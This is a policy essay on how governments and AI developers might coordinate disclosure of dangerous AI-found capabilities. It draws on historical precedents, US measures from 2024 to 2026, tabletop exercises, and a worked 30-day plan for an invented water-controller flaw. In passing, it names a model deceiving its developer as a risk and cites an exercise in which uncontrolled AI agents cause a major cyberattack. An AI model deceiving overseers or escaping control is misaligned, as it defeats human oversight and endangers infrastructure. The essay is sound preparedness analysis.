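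Scientists handled a smaller case more successfully soon afterwards. In October 2013, public health researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, a very powerful poison. They withheld the gene's sequence and said from the start that they would release it once an antitoxin was available. Doctors did not need the sequence to treat patients. Other scientists later found that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public.

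### Cryptographers who showed their papers to the NSA

American cryptographers had been through a similar dispute in the 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the organisers of an engineering conference that some of its papers might break arms export law. The agency's director denied any attempt to suppress the research. The conference went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers to make sure their universities would back them legally. The next spring the US patent office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

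A study group of nine, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer, looked for a compromise. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes its 1981 recommendations. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It proposed inviting authors to send the agency their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director. Neither authors nor journals would have to follow the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

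By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It objected to two and settled both cases to the authors' satisfaction. Pierce (1984) argued in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the scheme had failed, quoting the journalist James Bamford's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the scheme was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for few changes, and that it had apparently done no lasting harm to research.

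According to early figures, researchers submitted 46 papers in about a year and a half. Wallerstein wrote that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was perhaps a third of the total. That was respectable for a voluntary scheme, but it left a serious gap because the NSA mainly worried about a single "blockbuster" paper that would damage national security, and its author might never submit anything.

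The scheme mattered less as the field grew. It had suited a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, but companies and foreign universities soon did more of the work. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle and agreed not to publish it when the NSA objected. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an internet newsgroup.

### When part of a finding can stay secret

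Withholding part of a finding works best when few people have it and others cannot easily recreate it. In 1979 the US government won a court order to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the order ended after a newspaper printed similar information. The encryption methods withheld in 2026 are easier to keep secret for now, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and some government agencies are known to have been involved. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a model that has found an attack once could find it again for another user. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore said in their joint statement that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks, though these safeguards do not apply to rivals' models.

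Somebody also has to decide who may read the withheld part. That decision should be much easier for encryption than it was for bird flu, because a bank can install the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones. The full methods would mainly be useful to a few cryptographers who could check them and judge whether they threaten other algorithms. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared its lattice findings privately in November before publishing them. Neither the companies nor the NSA has said whether any independent expert can read the methods they are still withholding.

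A list of readers needs an organisation to run it. The NSA has the secure rooms, specialists and experience that WHO's group could not assemble in 2012. It also has an interest in breaking foreign codes, so an author or company that disagrees with it needs another body to appeal to. The 1981 appeal panel, with a majority chosen outside the agency, is a good model. Whoever runs the list will also need help from the export authorities, because showing unpublished code-breaking methods to a cryptographer in Belgium might require a licence even though publishing them might not.

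Finally, secrecy should have a set date on which somebody must justify continuing it. In 1980, the National Science Foundation asked one holder of a cryptography grant to delay publishing potentially classifiable results, on the condition that officials finished their review within 60 days. The flu researchers' pause shows that such dates can slip, but a missed date gives outsiders a reason to ask why. Nobody has announced a review date for the encryption methods. The first half of 2027 would be a sensible time for the first review, because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems then.

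The reviewers could consider the names of the affected algorithms separately from the methods. NSABB wanted to publish the main conclusion about bird flu and withhold only the details, but in 2026 officials withheld part of the conclusion too. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, described an "information vacuum" that people filled with dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Outsiders had made a plausible guess at the algorithms within hours, so there is much less reason to keep the names secret than the methods.

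The methods may not be harmless for many years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Publishing them was safe because neither affected any system in use. Elliptic curves, however, will remain in passports, bank cards and industrial equipment long after phones and browsers have stopped using them, and rivals will probably find the methods for attacking them well before those older systems are replaced. At each review, officials would therefore need to ask both how many old systems are left and who else is likely to have the methods.

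## Proposed procedures for AI and a worked example

Researchers published plans for handling a dangerous AI capability almost two years before the bank meeting of April 2026. The US government has since adopted parts of these plans, nearly all as voluntary measures. Several governments have also rehearsed AI crises, but most rehearsals start with an attack or an accident, so officials have had little practice handling the weeks between a company's first call to government and a public warning.

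### Two proposals from 2024

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* illustrates its finder, coordinator and defender roles with a hypothetical case. Partway through training, a company finds that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the government coordinator, who passes the report to CISA, the lead agency for cyber threats. CISA repeats the company's test and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in several industries' systems so that the owners can repair them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

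The example's happy ending assumes that rivals will be slow to catch up and that software maintainers can repair flaws quickly. Both assumptions look optimistic after 2026, because rivals have been catching up in months and maintainers have struggled to repair flaws as fast as models find them.

The proposal is more realistic about why companies might stay silent. They fear that officials will leak their trade secrets, and they may break the law by gathering evidence, for example if a tester prompts a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons. The proposal therefore calls for Congress to create a legally protected way to report. It also calls for a lead agency for each kind of risk, because nobody is clearly responsible for newer ones such as a model that deceives its developer.

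*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how a government would learn of an emergency if the company did not report it. In one scenario, employees worry that a new model threatens national security but don't know whom in government to contact. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such an emergency, regular interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power stations. A permanent emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The government would also write plans for particular emergencies, decide in advance what would trigger each plan, and hold regular drills.

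### What the United States has adopted

CISA wrote an early official procedure after two exercises in 2024. The first took place on 13 June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, spent four hours on a simulated crisis, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA did not publish the scenario, but WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) told water utilities that it involved a security incident in a system that uses AI. CISA used the second exercise to test a draft of its playbook.

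The finished version came out on 14 January 2025. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), it explains how AI developers and their customers can voluntarily share security information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the group that had worked on Log4j. A developer could use the same channel to report that its own model can attack others. But CISA designed the exercises around "AI security incident collaboration", and a capability that has not been used in an attack is not an incident.

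In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Homeland Security would set it up with CAISI and ONCD, and that it would be the first ISAC not tied to one industry. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in February 2026 that government and industry were still discussing the center and that he knew of no completion date.

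*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology companies' IT-ISAC, had already objected that the existing centres could do the job. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is probably right about water utilities, which gain little from joining a second centre. They lack a connection between AI developers and WaterISAC, but a small office with no members of its own could provide one.

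President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 came closer to creating the coordinator proposed in 2024. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteered. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), requires the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and confirm any that are found. The clearinghouse must also prioritize repairs and help distribute them, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

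The clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, so its job is narrower than the proposed coordinator's. A company whose model could design a virus or break an encryption method would have to report it somewhere else. The framework covers more of the problem by offering "trusted partners" early access to powerful models. But the government will identify those models with a classified benchmark, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), so most people who run water plants could not read the results.

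The AI task force that the White House set up in the autumn did not include CISA, which has the most experience of warning infrastructure operators. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. By contrast, a report in August had proposed making AI its own critical infrastructure sector with CISA as the lead agency, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Industry is also making its own plans. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which launched in May, mainly aims to change how the country prepares for a major cyber crisis, Geller (2026) reported in an article on the coalition.

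### What the exercises tested

The exercises most relevant to emergency briefings involved senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model that the government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether this was a crisis instead of responding to it. Nobody independent could test the model, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. They also did not know how exposed their own infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

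In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had over the first developer. Across the sessions, participants found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

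RAND, the American research institute that ran those sessions with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, has also simulated meetings of the US National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups that faced a huge cyberattack and learned, a week later in the game, that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The groups preferred different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. They asked for a way to analyse unfamiliar models quickly, backup systems for infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

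Another scenario involved the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants in ten exercises ranked disease surveillance and early warning as the most important need, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026).

These findings are informed opinions. RAND's American exercises last two hours and require no preparation, so they are good at revealing what officials would miss in a crisis, but they can't show that a hotline or a written plan would work.

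France's cyber agency, ANSSI, held a larger exercise during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. About 200 people from 20 countries worked through two attacks on the AI supply chain, meaning the outside models, data and software that an AI system depends on. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that information about flaws in AI systems was still little known and rarely shared. Participants also wanted official alerts to be understandable to the data scientists who would have to act on them. The agency published the exercise materials in English for others to use.

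Other exercises have covered neighbouring problems:

- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which officials received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. This comes closest to a capability disclosure, because the players had to decide what to do before they knew what had happened.
- In June 2026 more than 5,000 people rehearsed attacks on European railways and shipping. They tested the EU's revised plan for cyber crises for the first time, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026), but the exercise was not about AI.
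- In July members of two US House committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing, which its makers had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations (CSIS's *Red Kraken*).
- In October the G7 finance ministers agreed to rehearse AI risks to banking but set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

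Curi (2026) reported in Axios that AI companies have made their own plans for the "day after" a disaster, including for a public revolt against the industry. None of the published accounts describes an exercise that begins with a company phoning a government about a capability nobody has used.

### Thirty days with a flaw in most water systems

In one possible case for such an exercise, a developer is testing an unreleased model on the software of an industrial controller, the Tarnwell 40. The controller runs pumps and chemical dosing at 30,000 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. The model finds three flaws that together let an intruder change the controller's settings over the internet. The controller, its market share and the schedule are invented, but the agencies are real.

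| Stage | Who learns of it | What they receive, and its marking | Who checks | What starts the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | CAISI and CISA | The product, the possible harm and the number of people who know; TLP:RED | The developer repeats the attack on a second controller | The second attack works |
| Day 1 | The manufacturer, Idaho National Laboratory and the EPA | The full method for the manufacturer and the laboratory, a summary for the EPA; TLP:RED | The laboratory, on controllers it buys itself | The laboratory's attack works |
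| Day 4 | The NSA, WaterISAC and the Canadian and British cyber agencies | Affected versions, temporary protection and the publication date; TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The manufacturer and the laboratory test a repair | The repair works, and day 21 arrives |
| Day 21 | 30 maintenance companies and 10 large utilities | A work schedule and instructions; TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Five of the utilities test the update | Day 28 arrives |
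| Day 28 | Everyone | The public statement, the update and an open call; TLP:CLEAR | CISA and WaterISAC count the repairs | Day 30 arrives |
| Day 30 | Everyone | The first count, corrections and the date of the next notice; TLP:CLEAR | Independent engineers review the repair | |

The developer calls both agencies at once, because CAISI understands the model and CISA knows how to warn utilities. It then sends a written report through CISA's system, which offers the best legal protection. During the call they agree to publish on day 28, and anyone who wants a later date must give a reason in writing. CISA starts a list of everyone who knows and tells them not to trade the manufacturer's shares. The manufacturer's repair engineers have to join the day 1 call themselves because of the RED marking.

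Idaho National Laboratory, which has long tested industrial equipment, tries to reproduce the attack from the written method without the developer's help. If it fails, officials pause the plan and find out why. The laboratory also runs the best open-weight model on its own machines to see whether it finds the same flaws. It shouldn't use a commercial model over the internet, because that would send the secret to another company. If the open-weight model finds the flaws, officials have to assume that attackers can do the same and that waiting for day 28 is no longer safe.

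From day 4, the NSA looks for signs that foreign hackers already know about the flaws. It can answer yes or no in an unclassified note without revealing how it knows. The Canadian and British agencies get more than three weeks to find their own controllers. WaterISAC checks whether the instructions make sense in a real plant. At a small plant, for example, disconnecting the controller may mean somebody has to drive there twice a day to read the gauges.

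The maintenance companies come next because many small utilities have nobody to install an update. Even many local governments report fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The companies receive a schedule so that they can keep technicians free, but not yet the update itself, which could reveal the flaws. Only the five test utilities have it before day 28, and the manufacturer's staff install it for them.

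Officials draft the public statement on day 1 and revise it as they learn more. A leak, an attack or a discovery by somebody else would make them publish immediately, with advice to disconnect the controller if the update isn't ready. If everything goes to plan, the statement on day 28, a Tuesday, reads:

> An AI company testing an unreleased model has found flaws in the Tarnwell 40 controller that could let an intruder change how a water system runs. Officials know of no attacks using these flaws. Water utilities should disconnect the controller from the internet today and install version 5.1 before reconnecting it. Customers do not need to do anything. CISA will publish its next update at noon Eastern on Thursday, including how many utilities have made the repair.

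An open call modeled on the Log4j calls follows that afternoon. The hardest part is reaching utilities that don't read CISA's notices. Senate Democrats asked Homeland Security in a letter how it would get repairs "to the right owners and operators" of local systems. One answer would be to give each state's drinking water office a list of the state's utilities that have not confirmed the repair by day 30, and have its staff phone them.

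By then a repair exists for the flaws, but the model can still find others. Before the model is released, the developer and CAISI need to test whether its safeguards would stop a customer from repeating the search. Meanwhile, the Treasury's clearinghouse could agree with the developer on which other controllers to examine first, and ask their manufacturers to have repair teams ready.

### How many organisations can keep a secret?

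By day 4, ten organisations, including the developer, know about the flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the secret in any week, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it over four weeks, or 40 organisation-weeks, is 0.995<sup>40</sup>, about 82 percent. With 50 organisations, it is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, about 37 percent.

The plan falls between the two because the other 40 organisations join only for the last week. The last column of the table adds another invented risk, a 5 percent chance each week that an outsider finds the flaws without any leak.

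| Who knows | Chance of no leak in four weeks | Chance of no leak and no rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 organisations throughout | 82% | 67% |
| 10 organisations, then 50 in the last week | 67% | 55% |
| 50 organisations throughout | 37% | 30% |

At the same rate, telling all 30,000 utilities privately would produce about 150 leaks a week. The plan therefore has no confidential stage for them and goes straight from telling 50 organisations to telling everyone.

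Officials also need to estimate what the warning achieves to decide whether the 40 are worth telling early. Suppose that with a week to prepare, the 40 can bring forward repairs at 20,000 utilities by a week. That prevents 140,000 utility-days of exposure, where a utility-day is one day that one utility spends unrepaired after the flaws become known. The extra week of wider sharing raises the chance of a leak by about 15 percentage points. A leak in that week would come three and a half days early on average and expose all 30,000 utilities, adding 105,000 utility-days. Multiplying by 15 percent gives an expected increase of about 16,000 utility-days, far less than the 140,000 prevented.

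If officials told the 40 on the first day instead, the benefit would stay the same, because the companies need only a week. The chance of a leak would rise by about 45 percentage points, and a leak would come two weeks early on average. The expected loss would be about 190,000 utility-days, more than the warning saves. On these figures, the timing of the larger group's briefing matters more than the decision to brief them at all.

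The 0.5 percent is a guess, and the precedents suggest that no single rate fits every group. About 150 vendors knew of the DNS flaw in 2008. If each had held the details for four weeks on average, the same rate would have meant only a 5 percent chance that none of them leaked, yet apparently none did. News of the April bank meeting reached Bloomberg in two days, though only a handful of banks attended. Engineers repairing a product seem much better at keeping quiet than people who have attended a dramatic meeting.

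The calculation also treats all leaks as equal and independent. But a reporter who hears a rumour from one company will phone the others, and several utilities may share a contractor with poor security. Large companies have more people who can talk. The risk also grows towards the end, as technicians notice cancelled holidays and test updates. A leak that the Tarnwell 40 has a problem does less damage than a leak of the method. A spy who steals the method may use it for months without anyone noticing. Officials could improve the estimate by recording how long each embargo lasts and how it ends.

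### Objections to a fixed procedure

A plan written for pumps would suit many other emergencies badly. The encryption findings of 2026 needed no new repair, so waiting four weeks to warn people would have achieved little, and a dangerous virus has no manufacturer to notify. But these differences mostly affect the middle of the plan. In every case somebody has to answer the first call, find an independent checker, set a publication date and record who knows. Officials can set those steps in advance and leave the choice of whom to warn to people who understand the threat.

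Officials may also abandon the procedure under pressure, sometimes rightly. For example, three days of laboratory tests would be too long if an attack had already begun. The procedure therefore has to state when officials may skip a stage, as the rule on immediate publication does here. Otherwise they will decide for themselves, and they are likely to leave out groups not represented in the discussion, such as small utilities and foreign governments.

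A fixed publication date might discourage companies from calling. A developer that phones CAISI knows that the public will hear about its model in 28 days, perhaps in the middle of a launch. Some developers will prefer a private talk with no deadline. Others may find it easier to call if they know in advance who will be told and what each recipient will receive, because fear of leaks is one of their main reasons for staying silent. It is hard to say which group is larger, though this would matter less if developers had a legal duty to report.

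Agencies also could not run this procedure for every serious flaw. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 in under two months. Coordinated disclosure has to remain the normal route, with the emergency procedure reserved for flaws that could interrupt an essential service across much of a country. People will disagree about which flaws qualify, but one wrong decision either way is less harmful than issuing so many alarms that utilities start to ignore them.

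The objection that nobody is clearly in charge is harder to answer. The Treasury has the clearinghouse, CAISI has the agreements with developers, the NSA has the specialists and the White House has the task force. CISA, which would do most of the work in the water case, is not on that task force. A schedule won't settle which of them decides on day 4 that Canada may be told, and a tidy one could even hide the disagreement until a real call comes. A drill would expose it at little cost. Someone from an AI company could ring the duty number on a Sunday in August with an invented finding, and the organisers could time how long a usable message takes to reach a water plant in Kansas.
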